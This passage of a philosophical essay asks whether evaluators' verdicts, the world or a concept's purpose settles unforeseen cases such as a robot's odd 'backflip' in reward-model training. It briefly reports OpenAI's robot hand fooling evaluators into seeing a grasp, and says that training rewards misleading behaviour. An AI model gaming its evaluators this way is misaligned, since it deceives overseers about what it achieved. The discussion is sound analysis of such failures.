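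Now suppose someone records height as a percentage, from 0 to 100. The clips and verdicts stay the same, but a weight of 0.04 on height is now enough to produce a four-point lead, and such a small weight incurs very little penalty. The rule with the lowest penalty puts almost all the weight on height, and the predicted chance that an evaluator prefers the roll falls from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. Engineers usually put their measurements on a common scale to avoid this, but their choice of scale is then part of the bias.

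The starting point can matter just as much. Suppose there is no penalty, and training begins with a weight of 3 on rotation and 0 on height. Because $r$ and $h$ are equal in every judged clip, each comparison moves both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at 3 however long training continues. The weights end at 3.5 and 0.5, and the model gives the roll a 95 per cent chance against the jump.

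The procedure that adjusts the weights also matters in real networks. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) compares two common procedures, SGD and Adam, on tasks where a network must learn to identify its inputs from indirect feedback. Starting from the same networks and using the same batches of data, the two procedures led to different explanations that both fitted.

For the team of gymnasts, such a bias might happen to give the odd flip the right score. The other team's concept doesn't determine a right score, but their reward model would still give the flip an equally definite one.

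### Two hundred and seventy models and a string of brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to label strings of brackets true or false. Two rules fitted the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to pair with an earlier opening one. Both rules label "(())" true and "(()" false, but ")(" is true under the counting rule and false under the nesting rule.

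Each model learned from a million strings on which the rules agree and reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads (parts of a network that pick out which symbols to use) and the strength of the penalty on large weights. For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. They tested all 270 models on 1,000 strings where the rules disagree.

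One cluster of models labelled almost all the new strings true, as the counting rule requires, and another mostly followed the nesting rule. One-layer models never learned nesting, while two- and three-layer models could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the random start. The penalty on large weights pushed one- and three-layer models towards counting but two-layer models towards nesting. Which rule was simplest seems to have depended on the network, even if every learner picks the simplest rule that fits.

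A small third cluster of one-layer models, trained without the penalty, labelled a new string true whenever it began with an opening bracket. That rule would mislabel half of the false strings in the training data, and the models did not follow it there. Li and colleagues suspect that the models picked up the rule early in training and that later training suppressed it only on familiar strings. If so, a model that judges familiar cases well may still judge a new case by a rule that doesn't fit the familiar ones.

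Li and colleagues found a similar split among 79 language models that learned to turn English statements into questions. The examples fit both moving the first auxiliary verb to the front and moving the main one. Only the second rule turns "The dog that can swim has eaten" into "Has the dog that can swim eaten?", which English speakers know is correct. In the bracket experiment, by contrast, the researchers counted nesting as the correct rule only as a convention for reporting results, and nothing in the training strings favoured it. If they had meant nesting all along, the counting models would have been mistaken, but if they had meant only to teach the examples, there would have been no fact about which models were right. The experiment would have produced the same 270 models in either case.

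### From brackets to love and freedom

The reward model for the backflip started from random weights. A reward model for written answers usually starts from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, which gives it a much richer inductive bias. Brian Christian, who had suggested replacing "backflip" with "kindness", has since studied how much of that bias remains after reward training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues built reward models from two language models, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 2, using identical preferences and training settings. They then used the reward models to score one-word answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

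The reward models based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those based on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "family", lower. With about 77,000 preferences, the difference shrank during the first 4,000 training steps and then levelled off without disappearing. In a separate series using between 13,000 and 106,000 preferences, more data reduced the difference further, and about 100,000 preferences seemed necessary to overcome most of it. Reward models based on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 preferences.

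This is weaker evidence of underdetermination than the brackets, because two models trained on the same preferences may not fit them equally well. One-word answers are also a narrow test. But the experiment, unlike the brackets, illustrates how enough comparisons could make the two reward models agree on whether love is greater than freedom, even if people have no settled view about it. That agreement would only show that the data had overcome the models' different starting points.

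Reward models can also differ when they share their training data and nearly all their weights. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) attached ten final layers to one partly trained language model, froze the rest, and trained the layers on the same preference dataset of roughly 50,000 pairs. On four sets of test questions, the median variance of the ten scores for a single answer was above 3, or a typical disagreement of nearly two points. The gap between the better and the worse answer also varied, so the disagreement wasn't just from some models scoring every answer higher. However, this stage of training made only one pass over half the data, and longer training might have removed some of the disagreement.

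Developers sometimes try to choose the bias deliberately. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) repeats an experiment on six language models. Some copies of each model first learned from material linking cream cheese with affordability, and others from material linking it with America. Both groups then received the same training to favour cream cheese. Liking cream cheese is consistent with liking cheap things or liking American things, and the earlier material was meant to determine which of these the model would generalise to. It worked in some cases, but the effect varied a lot between models. In three of the six, copies that had seen the American material were less pro-American with the cream-cheese training than without it.

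The same training can even have opposite effects, depending on the state of the model when it begins. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports an experiment that took versions of a model saved at different stages of its initial training and gave them the same extra training on insecure computer code. Some became more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions, and others became slightly safer.

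### Grue emeralds and strange sums

Philosophers knew about underdetermination long before reward models existed. The best-known example is Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. Given some future date, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. So the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", yet the two predict different colours for an emerald first examined after that date.

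Goodman concluded that the form of a definition can't separate good predicates from bad ones, so "grue" can't be ruled out because its definition mentions a date. Suppose a language starts with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which covers blue things examined before the date and green things not examined before it. In that language, the definition of "green" needs a date, because green things are grue if examined before it and bleen otherwise. Goodman instead separated good predicates from bad ones by their entrenchment. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so in his view they are entitled to prefer "green" when the evidence is equal.

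Entrenchment works much like an inductive bias that comes from the history of a language. The Hopper's small reward model had no such history to make it favour the rules a person would find natural. Still, every emerald in the riddle has a colour. The next one out of the ground will be green or blue whether or not we can tell from our evidence which to expect.

Saul Kripke's rule-following sceptic, drawn from Wittgenstein's later work, goes further. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022), someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, the answer should be 5. All the person's past sums fit both addition and quaddition.

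The sceptic allows the person a perfect memory and access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour, and asks which of these facts makes it true that they meant addition. A general instruction they had in mind doesn't settle the question, because its words could also have had a deviant meaning. Their disposition to give the sum doesn't settle it either, because nobody has a disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, and the sceptic can redefine quaddition to differ from addition only for those numbers. Nor does the fact that addition is the simpler hypothesis, since people can mean complicated things. If no fact makes such a claim true, nobody ever means anything by a word. Kripke called this conclusion "insane and intolerable", and looked for a way to keep ordinary talk of meaning without the facts that the sceptic demands.

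Open texture is the much more modest claim that some possible cases have no answer. It is consistent with "plus" meaning addition, "green" not meaning grue, and the Hopper's stiff-legged flip being a backflip. Shapiro and Roberts deny that their view leads to general scepticism about meaning, unless one insists that a word's meaning must settle its application in every conceivable circumstance. They call a word clear if it is defined well enough for the situations in which people use it, and precise if it is defined for all situations. Throughout the Hopper's training, "backflip" was clear and did not have to be precise.

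The comparison with the sceptic also shows that the judged examples alone can't establish a gap in the concept. The evaluators' verdicts fit both a rule that admits the odd flip and a rule that excludes it, but past verdicts also fit both "green" and "grue", and past sums fit both addition and quaddition. If fitting both rules were enough to show a gap, every new case would be unsettled, including the stiff-legged flip. The case for a gap has to rest on something else, and an obvious place to look is what the evaluators would say if someone showed them the odd flip.

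## Whether the evaluator's own verdict settles the case

Perhaps the odd flip is a backflip if and only if the evaluators would call it one on seeing it. On this view, what people call a flip when they see it determines whether it is a backflip, so "I know it when I see it" is more than an excuse for lacking a definition.

Plato's *Euthyphro* contains an early dispute of this kind. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others, but Euthyphro thinks that acts are pious because the gods love them, while Socrates thinks that the gods love them because they are pious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* uses their disagreement to introduce the philosopher Crispin Wright's test for which of them is right about a given concept. A concept is judgement-dependent if the verdicts that suitable judges would give in suitable conditions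 determine which cases it covers. If something else determines which cases it covers, even the best verdicts only track them.

### Wright's test

Colour is the case where Euthyphro's answer is most plausible. Wright describes good conditions for judging it in some detail. The surface is in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in the light one gets outdoors and out of shadow at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The judge has normal eyesight, pays attention, understands the colour word, and has no doubt that all this is so. Call these conditions $C$. Wright's formula for any concept $F$ is then

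$$C \rightarrow (x \text{ is } F \leftrightarrow S \text{ judges that } x \text{ is } F)$$

In words: when conditions $C$ hold, a thing is F if and only if a suitable judge $S$ judges that it is.

Wright puts $C$ at the front to avoid a problem with a simpler formula, which would count a thing as green whenever a judge would call it green if the conditions were good. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green cloth in the dark, and turning on the light would make it change to green. The simpler formula would count it as green while it was still red. Wright's version avoids this mistake but has no consequences for things in the dark, which Hindriks (2006), in *Acceptance-dependence*, regards as a limitation we must accept to solve the problem. Backflips don't require this limitation, because playing a recording doesn't change the flip. We can therefore ask what judges would say about any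 movement the Hopper made, including the many that nobody watched.

The formula could be true whether verdicts fix the extension or track it, just as Socrates and Euthyphro could agree about which acts the gods love. Wright therefore adds four requirements:

- One can state $C$ in full, without a clause that guarantees a correct verdict.
- $C$ does not presuppose which things are F.
- Anyone who has the concept can know that the formula is true just by thinking about it.
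- The best explanation of all this is that the verdicts fix the extension.

$C$ can't be "whatever it takes to be right", because the formula would then be true of every concept and couldn't separate Euthyphro's cases from Socrates's. Suppose a judge is in whatever conditions it takes to be right about the number of coins in a jar. Then the jar holds 211 coins if and only if the judge says so, but this is trivially true and doesn't show that the judge's opinion fixes the number. "Ideal conditions" have the same problem if they are simply the ones in which people get the answer right. Wright therefore uses normal conditions, such as ordinary daylight.

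Pain is the reason for the last requirement. People who sincerely judge that they are in pain are right, and anyone who has the concept knows this. They are right because they feel the pain directly, not because their judgment produces it.

Shape fails the test. To judge whether something is pear-shaped, a person has to look at it from several sides, and its shape must not change while they do. Putting that second requirement into $C$ presupposes that the thing already has a shape. Several people could look from different sides at once, so that it needn't stay the same shape, but when looking and measuring disagree, people go by the measurement. They have learned from experience that careful looking usually agrees with careful measuring, and couldn't have known it just by understanding the word "square".

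Moral concepts fail for another reason. The description of a suitable judge takes for granted some of what the verdict was supposed to settle. Someone judging whether a remark was culpably insensitive needs to know the facts and think clearly, but they also need decent moral standards, and nobody can say which standards are decent without already making moral judgements.

Applied to the odd flip, the view that the evaluators' verdict settles the case needs four claims to be true:

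1. Verdicts on backflips fix what counts as one, and don't merely track it.
2. One can describe good conditions for watching a flip without mentioning the right answer.
3. One can likewise say who the suitable judges are, and when they should judge.
4. Those judges would give a verdict on the odd flip, and the same one.

### The hand that wasn't grasping

OpenAI's robot hand hovered in front of an object and only seemed to grasp it. The evaluators wrongly judged that it had grasped the object, even though they presumably had normal eyesight, understood the word "grasp" and saw no reason for doubt. This is a problem for the claim that evaluators' verdicts determine what a concept covers.

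A defender can say that a single flat picture never provided good conditions for judging a grasp, and that the thick white lines OpenAI added to show depth improved them. That seems right, but the new picture was better because it let people see whether the hand was holding the object, which was a fact independent of anyone's opinion. One could have checked it by raising the arm to see if the object came too. Grasping is therefore like being pear-shaped, in that a physical test can correct a visual judgment.

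Instruments can also establish much of what matters about a backflip, such as how far the body turned, when it left the floor, what touched the floor and how it landed. An evaluator can be wrong about any of these facts. The retired gymnasts reject any flip in which the torso touches the floor, so for them the measurements would completely settle whether the unusual flip counts as a backflip, and they would only be reporting the result. The other team has no such rule. Once its members know every measurement, no further instrument can correct them. If an evaluator's verdict determines anything about backflips, it does so in this situation.

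The robot hand example shows that $C$ should require judges to have all the physical facts before they classify anything. These facts are hard to list, because a camera angle can hide a gap, a support, or a second touch on the floor. Adding "and nothing misleads the evaluator" would cover every possibility, but it is another "whatever it takes" clause.

Wright met a similar problem with intentions. People are usually right about what they intend unless they are deceiving themselves, and nobody can list all the ways of doing that. He therefore left self-deception out of $C$ and presumed that it is absent unless there is evidence of it. That presumption is reasonable in ordinary life but much less so in reinforcement learning, where reward depends on evaluators' approval and a movement that fools them gets the same reward as one that deserves their approval. Training can therefore produce misleading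 behaviour that would hardly ever occur by accident.

*Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and self-knowledge* (2004) sets out two more general objections by the philosopher Mark Johnston, one of which concerns explanation. It seems true that John believes a tomato is red because it is red. If being red just meant that suitable judges would call it red, it should be equally true that John believes it is red because suitable judges, John included, would believe it is, which explains nothing. The argument assumes that two statements can replace each other in an explanation whenever reasoning alone shows them to be equivalent, and a defender could reject that assumption. The objection does fit clear backflips, though. When the Hopper turns over cleanly in one jump, the evaluator says yes because of what the Hopper did. With the odd flip, it isn't obvious that "she said yes because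 it was a backflip" would be true.

Johnston's other objection is that a judge must have the concept of a backflip before judging that something is one. If the concept already has an extension, the verdict can't fix it, and if it has none, the verdict has no content. Wright replies that he isn't trying to explain concepts in terms of something more basic, and that a judge can have a concept without its extension being fixed in advance of all judgement. The examples people learned from could also give the concept enough content for them to understand the question without settling whether an unusual flip counts. Whether the judge would then be discovering an answer or making a new decision is a separate question.

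### A clip, slow motion or an explanation

The people who taught the Hopper to backflip spent, on average, under four seconds on each comparison, and the paid contractors on the standard tasks took three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues found that people shown very short clips spent most of their time working out what was happening, so the team chose the shortest length at which this was no longer true.

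Suppose the odd flip lasts two and a half seconds, a second longer than a training clip, so no clip can contain all of it. One clip might show the Hopper turning half over and landing on its torso, and another might show it rising from its torso and landing on its foot. Under their guide, contractors judge only what they actually see in the clip. An evaluator who followed that rule would see a fall in one clip and a strange recovery in the other, and would never judge the flip as a whole. So training clips can't be the suitable condition for judging any movement longer than a clip.

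Slow motion would show the whole movement, but it also changes how the movement looks. If the torso touches the floor for a tenth of a second, the touch may look like a bounce at normal speed. Slowed down ten times, it lasts a full second and looks like a rest. Both films show the same movement, and the meaning of "backflip" gives no basis for choosing one speed over the other.

If the judges were given a full explanation instead, there would be no neutral way to decide what to include. Learning that gymnasts distinguish flips by what touches the floor would give them a reason to deny that the Hopper did a backflip, but learning that it has no hands and only three hinges might make them more willing to count the movement as one. Telling them "everything relevant" doesn't solve the problem, because what is relevant depends on what makes something a backflip. Wright's conditions for judging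 the insensitive remark have the same difficulty, since they include all the "morally-relevant considerations".

### Whose verdict

A suitable judge presumably has to know what a backflip is. If that means classifying every flip correctly, including the odd one, the judge's verdict is correct by definition. It could instead mean having learned from the usual examples and getting the clear cases right. Both teams of evaluators meet that standard, but the gymnasts would reject the odd flip and some of the other team might accept it. In that case the same flip would be both a backflip and not a backflip, because Wright's formula applies to every suitable judge.

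An obvious repair is to say that the two teams have different concepts. Hindriks thinks that people have different concepts if their inclinations to apply a word differ in the relevant way. The question then becomes whether the odd flip is a backflip according to this team's concept. That works if the members of each team share one concept, but there is evidence that people share concepts less than they think.

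Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States to compare either animals or politicians. Each person had one target and judged which member of each of 36 pairs was more similar to it. For example, someone whose target was a finch had to say whether it was more like a whale or a penguin. Everyone saw each pair twice, and each time also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with their choice.

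People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88 per cent of the time, so they weren't answering at random. Marti and colleagues put the average agreement between people at 50 per cent. They used a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar answers, adding groups only when the data support them. With up to about 100 people per word, they found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. Unless nearly everyone agreed with them, participants tended to guess that about two-thirds did, even for answers that almost nobody else gave.

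In a second experiment, 1,000 other people answered yes-or-no questions about features. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided on whether seals are graceful. The number of groups was similar, at 6 to 11 for animals.

The 50 per cent figure may not measure plain agreement between pairs of people. When a question has two possible answers, two random members of a large group will agree at least about half the time, however evenly the group is split, but Marti and colleagues report figures as low as 33 per cent for some words. The findings about the groups and the guesses don't depend on this figure.

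A more important limitation is that the experiment measured people's sense of similarity more than the extension of their concepts. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still agree about exactly which birds are finches. The Hopper's evaluators were also judging likeness, so the experiment fits their case rather well, but it is weaker evidence that they would disagree about the odd flip itself. It does suggest that an evaluator who feels sure of a verdict, and sure that colleagues would agree, can't take either feeling as a sign that they all share a concept.

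### Judges who change as they judge

If everyone went colour-blind tomorrow, ripe tomatoes would presumably still be red. Wright gets this result by using the verdicts of judges as they actually are, even for situations in which judges would be different. Without some such rule, a change in people's eyes would change the colours of things. The philosopher Simon Blackburn similarly argues that maltreating animals wouldn't become morally permissible if everyone came to think it was.

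For backflips, this means today's judges set the standard. Suppose that in twenty years robots routinely do flips in two jumps, and everybody calls them backflips. On Hindriks's account, a judge whose reactions change in this way has acquired a different concept, and the extension of the old one stays the same. The account seems less well suited to changes in people's standards that happen within an hour.

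Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students at Harvard 1,000 dots, one at a time and for half a second each, in colours ranging from very purple to very blue. The students had to say whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students. By the last 200, those students were calling dots blue that they had not called blue at the start. The students for whom the proportion stayed the same hardly changed at all. There were only 21 people in the analysis, but the researchers repeated the experiment in several forms:

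| What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer | "Blue" still widened |
| Told people to be consistent, and paid some of them for it | "Blue" still widened |
| Made blue dots rarer suddenly instead of gradually | "Blue" still widened |
| Made blue dots more common | "Blue" narrowed |
| Used 800 faces, and made threatening ones rarer | More faces seemed threatening |
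| Used 240 research proposals, and made unethical ones rarer | People rejected more of the ambiguous proposals |

The dots are a problem for Wright because colour is his best example. A student who sees the same dot near the beginning and near the end has the same eyes, the same screen and the same understanding of "blue", but may give different verdicts. If both sets of conditions count as suitable, his formula makes the dot both blue and not blue. This affects only dots near the middle of the range, since the students called the bluest dots blue throughout.

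Good flips became more common as the Hopper learned, so the experiment with more blue dots is the closest match, and it suggests that evaluators would get stricter. An evaluator might call the odd flip a backflip in the first ten minutes, among clips of a robot flailing on the floor, but reject it after watching hundreds of clean ones. Comparing two clips may not avoid this. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments that reproduced the shift in colour judgements. It also reports a task in which people rated how similar colours were without naming any category, and their ratings too depended on which other colours they had been seeing.

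Later work has made the effect look less universal. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a 2022 follow-up by Levari. When he made examples of a category rarer but also included more extreme ones, the effect shrank or vanished. People seem to judge each item partly by its place in the range they are seeing. Albrecht and Spektor also cite experiments in which judgements of body size shifted for pictures of women but not of men, which a purely automatic adjustment wouldn't explain.

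Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that many visual search studies had found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, because they become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that the direction can depend on whether people learn after each answer if they were right. An evaluator of backflips can't get that feedback on an unsettled case, because nobody has an answer to give.

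Expertise may matter as well. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts were more willing when they were common. The difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance, so it may not be reliable. The study could also measure accuracy, and the experts were more accurate whether fractures were rare or common. For the odd flip, no comparable test can show whether the gymnasts' or the others' judgements had drifted in the wrong direction.

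### When the judge says "neither"

Suppose a competent judge has watched the odd flip as often as she likes and says it is neither a backflip nor not a backflip. She doesn't judge it to be a backflip, so by Wright's formula it isn't one. The same formula should work for "not a backflip", and she doesn't judge it to be that either, so it also isn't not a backflip. These two conclusions contradict each other in ordinary logic.

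Hindriks's basic version of the formula refers to what a normal judge would believe *if* she formed a belief about whether the thing was F. This removes the contradiction by making her choose. One could also restrict the formula to cases in which judges do give a verdict. That seems more honest, but it leaves the other cases unsettled.

In *Vagueness, Response Dependence and Rule-Following*, Wright considers what competent judges do when a word really has a gap, as "smidget" does. His example is Timothy Williamson's invented word "dommal". All dogs are dommals, nothing that isn't a mammal is one, and there are no other rules. Asked whether a cat is a dommal, someone who understands the word will answer that there is nothing to go on, and anyone who insists that it is one has misunderstood the word.

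People treat borderline baldness differently. Some say a man with thinning hair is bald, others say he isn't, and the same person may say different things on different days. Nobody thinks either answer shows a poor grasp of the word. Wright concludes that ordinary vague words don't have gaps of the "dommal" kind. He distinguishes failing to reach a view, which is common with baldness, from judging that there is no view to reach, which is the right response to the cat.

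This gives us a way to find out what sort of case the odd flip is. If we showed it to a hundred people who know what a backflip is, they might agree that the word's meaning doesn't settle the case, as with "dommal". I suspect that many would instead give a hesitant yes or no, and that some would change their minds. The flip would then look more like borderline baldness, even though nobody had foreseen it. Either way, an evaluator's verdict wouldn't show that there was an answer beforehand, since people readily give verdicts on whether someone with thinning hair is bald.

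Wright suggests that if our verdicts help to set the standard for a word, it makes no sense to ask what the standard requires once those verdicts become unstable and conflict. He would therefore use judgement-dependence to explain why there may be nothing more to find out, rather than to extract an answer.

### What better conditions would cost

A defender of the evaluator's verdict can reply that all these problems come from judging in poor conditions. Suppose the judges came to the flip fresh and could watch all of it from any side, at any speed, with a list of everything that touched the floor. Suppose they also saw it among a standard mixture of other movements, talked the case over, and then gave verdicts on several different days. On this view, a verdict that held steady would settle the case. These conditions would have exposed the robot hand. They would also reduce careless answers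 and stop a judge's standards from drifting during a long session. The conditions can be described without reference to the right answer, so it isn't trivial to claim that a steady verdict reached under them is correct.

The difficulty is in choosing the standard mixture. If people judge by the range they are seeing, they may reject an odd flip when most of the others are perfect and accept the same flip when most are stumbles, so the choice of mixture may determine the answer. We can't tell whether a mixture distorts people's judgement without knowing where the concept's boundary belongs. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should start to count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't start to count jaywalking as assault when violent crime declines. To know which of these cases "backflip" resembles, we need to know something about the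 concept besides what people say when they see an example.

A more cautious defender could count a verdict only if it stays the same across every reasonable mixture, viewing speed and choice of judges. This is probably the best version of the view. The Hopper's clean flip would easily pass and a roll along the floor would easily fail, without anyone having to decide exactly what the conditions are. But the odd flip, which the view was supposed to decide, would probably get different verdicts in different conditions and so remain unsettled.

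It also moves a long way from the quick verdicts used to train the Hopper. Nobody has collected considered verdicts, and it is unclear whether a machine could predict them.

Careful judges with a full explanation might still all agree about the odd flip. They might refuse to call it a backflip because the torso took the robot's weight halfway through, or they might call it one because people wanted a robot that could get itself over backwards and land on its foot. Socrates could then fairly reply that the reason for their verdict made it right.

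## Whether the world or the concept's purpose settles the case

A judge may base a verdict on the odd flip on a fact about the movement or on the word's purpose. Either might make one answer right before anyone judges the flip. Movements may fall into kinds, and people who pointed at a few clips may have named one of those kinds without knowing where it ended. Or the word's purpose may extend to cases that nobody had in mind.

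### Water in 1750

The best-known argument that the world can fix an extension is in the philosopher Hilary Putnam's *Meaning and Reference* (1973). Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and rain is XYZ instead of H₂O. Nobody can distinguish the two liquids at normal temperatures and pressures. In 1750, before chemists knew what water was made of, an English speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts about what each called "water". Putnam holds that their words nevertheless applied to different liquids, so the Earth speaker would have been wrong to call a glass of XYZ "water".

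The explanation lies in how people teach such words. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means that the word covers the liquid in the glass and anything that is the same liquid. In symbols,

$$\text{for every possible } x:\quad x \text{ is water} \leftrightarrow x \text{ is the same liquid as } \textit{this}$$

where *this* is the actual liquid in the glass, even if $x$ belongs to an imaginary situation. Scientists have to discover what makes two samples the same liquid, and that can take a long time. Saul Kripke held a similar view. He called a word "rigid" if it refers to the same thing in every possible situation. Koslicki (2008), in *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms*, argues that the standard arguments don't establish rigidity, only that such words don't work by describing things. The weaker conclusion is enough to matter here, because it means that a concept can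 have a boundary that its users couldn't describe.

On this view, Waismann's substance that resembles gold but emits a strange radiation either shares the inner nature of the gold people have been pointing at or doesn't, and physicists can find out which. A group of things whose boundary is set by a shared inner nature is a natural kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts natural kinds with conventional ones, whose boundaries people draw.

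To name a natural kind by picking clips, the Hopper's evaluators would have had to mean "movements like these, and any other movement of the same kind". Chemists found a single relation between samples of water that explained how they boil, freeze and react. Movements, however, can be the same in many ways, including the path they take, the forces at the joints, what touches the floor and how far the body turns. The stiff-legged flip matches an ordinary backflip in only some of these respects, and people accept it as a backflip without asking which ones count. Putnam also allows that the samples someone points to may not share a nature, in which case some other condition determines what the word covers. Jade, for example, turned out to be two different minerals, and people went on calling both jade.

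Putnam describes a second way in which a word's meaning can go beyond what its user knows. He can't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" applies only to elms, because other people can tell the difference and he relies on them. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. An evaluator might likewise mean by "backflip" whatever gymnasts mean by it, in which case the touch of the torso probably rules out the odd flip. But that depends on whether she relies on gymnasts for the word's meaning. Shapiro and Roberts mention Daniel Lassiter's suggestion that people who use words for natural kinds are disposed to defer to certain other speakers. Someone who wants to know whether her ring is gold will accept the assayer's answer. An evaluator who hears about the gymnasts' rule might accept it, or might reply that it was never meant for one-legged robots. Putnam says that some words, such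 as "chair", involve no division of linguistic labour.

### The most natural candidate

David Lewis suggested a way for the world to help even where no hidden substance is waiting for a chemist. Some properties are more natural than others, in the sense that they mark real similarities between things. Being green is more natural than being grue. Sud, in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, sets out the theory that philosophers have built on this, which goes by the name of reference magnetism. The correct interpretation of a language is the one with the best combination of two features: it fits what speakers are disposed to say, and it assigns natural properties to their words. Addition and quaddition fit a person's past sums equally well, but addition is more natural, so "plus" means addition. (Sud notes that Lewis may only have floated the theory for the sake of argument.)

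The theory describes a kind of inductive bias that comes from the world rather than the learner. Recording height as a percentage changed which rule the reward model was biased towards, but it can't change which properties are natural. The theory also allows for human error. If a tired evaluator once called a half-turn a backflip, the property that best fits all her verdicts might include an awkward exception for that clip, but the concept can still refer to a more natural property without the exception.

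Consider three candidates for the meaning of "backflip", all of which fit the 900 comparisons:

- a full backward turn in a single flight
- a full backward turn from foot to foot, in any number of flights
- a full backward turn in a single flight before the year 2050, and a forward roll after that.

Reference magnetism rules out the third candidate. To choose between the first two, it needs a finer measure of naturalness than Lewis's green and grue require, and a rule for how much misfit a gain in naturalness can outweigh. Without these, we can say only that the meaning is whichever candidate does better, and that nothing decides between them if they tie. Sud argues that the theory has a more serious problem. He gives a proof that natural properties alone can't secure definite meanings for words like "dog" unless the meanings of logical words such as "something" can also be more or less natural.

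The philosopher Richard Boyd had a looser account of natural kinds. Members of a biological species have a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of underlying mechanisms, such as interbreeding and common descent. An animal can lack some of these properties and still belong to the species, and there is rarely a single feature that every member has and nothing else does. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, thinks Boyd put too much weight on the mechanisms and that what matters is the cluster's stability, whatever its cause.

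This describes backflips rather well. In people, a strong push from the feet, a fast backward turn, no contact with the floor on the way and a landing on the feet nearly always go together. The reasons are partly mechanical and partly anatomical, since a person who lands on their head halfway round is likely to be badly hurt. The simulated Hopper can't be hurt, so the optimizer was free to separate these properties, and the odd flip has most of the cluster but not all of it. Boyd accepted that natural kinds of this sort have indeterminate edges, and that anyone who drew a sharp line would be adding a distinction that doesn't exist in nature. So on this view, which makes the best case that "backflip" names a natural kind, we should expect no answer about whether a flip in two jumps is a backflip.

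### Would different learners find the same kind?

If kinds do exist in nature, one might expect different learners to discover the same ones. This is roughly the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI researcher John Wentworth developed in the early 2020s. Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away from it, and a short summary captures those that do. The hypothesis predicts that many different learners, human or artificial, will therefore arrive at the same summaries and use them as concepts.

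Wentworth and David Lorell proved a version of this in 2025. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin two thousand times. Its bias can be estimated from either the first thousand tosses or the second, and once the bias is known, the first thousand give no further help in predicting the second. The bias thus meets two conditions. Different parts of the evidence each reveal it, and it accounts for everything those parts have in common. If two learners make the same predictions, and each has a concept that meets both conditions, either concept can be translated into the other.

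Experiments give the hypothesis partial support. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared networks trained on pictures with networks trained on text. For each picture and its caption, they listed the items each network represented as most similar and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap with vision models was greater for better language models, but the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1.

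More recently, in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) asked language models and people whether characters in short stories had broken a rule. They had tested 13 models by the paper's 2026 revision. In the experiment that compared published stories with new ones, four models closely tracked human judgements on both, even though the new stories came after their training data ended. People and all four models gave slightly less weight to the rule's wording in the new stories, which nobody had predicted. The agreement is impressive, but all of these models learned from human writing and may have picked up the concepts from people. It doesn't follow that a learner with no access to human language would find those concepts in the world.

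Two results are evidence against full convergence. Some bracket-reading models relied on counting and others on nesting, and reward models still ranked words such as "love" differently after identical training.

The hypothesis is plausible for ordinary backflips. An observer can predict much of the turn and landing from the take-off, so any learner that has to predict how bodies move has a reason to form a concept of a backflip. But Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to learners that already make the same predictions, and two learners who agree about every flip they have seen may still make different predictions about a robot that lands on its torso. Even if they agreed exactly about how the robot would move next, their shared concept might not settle whether the whole movement counts as one flip or two jumps.

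### Three clauses and two strange flips

Mechanics might still supply an answer if someone wrote down what a backflip is in physical terms. A reasonable attempt has three clauses:

1. The body takes off from its feet.
2. Before it touches the floor again, it turns backwards through 360 degrees about the axis that runs from side to side.
3. It lands on its feet.

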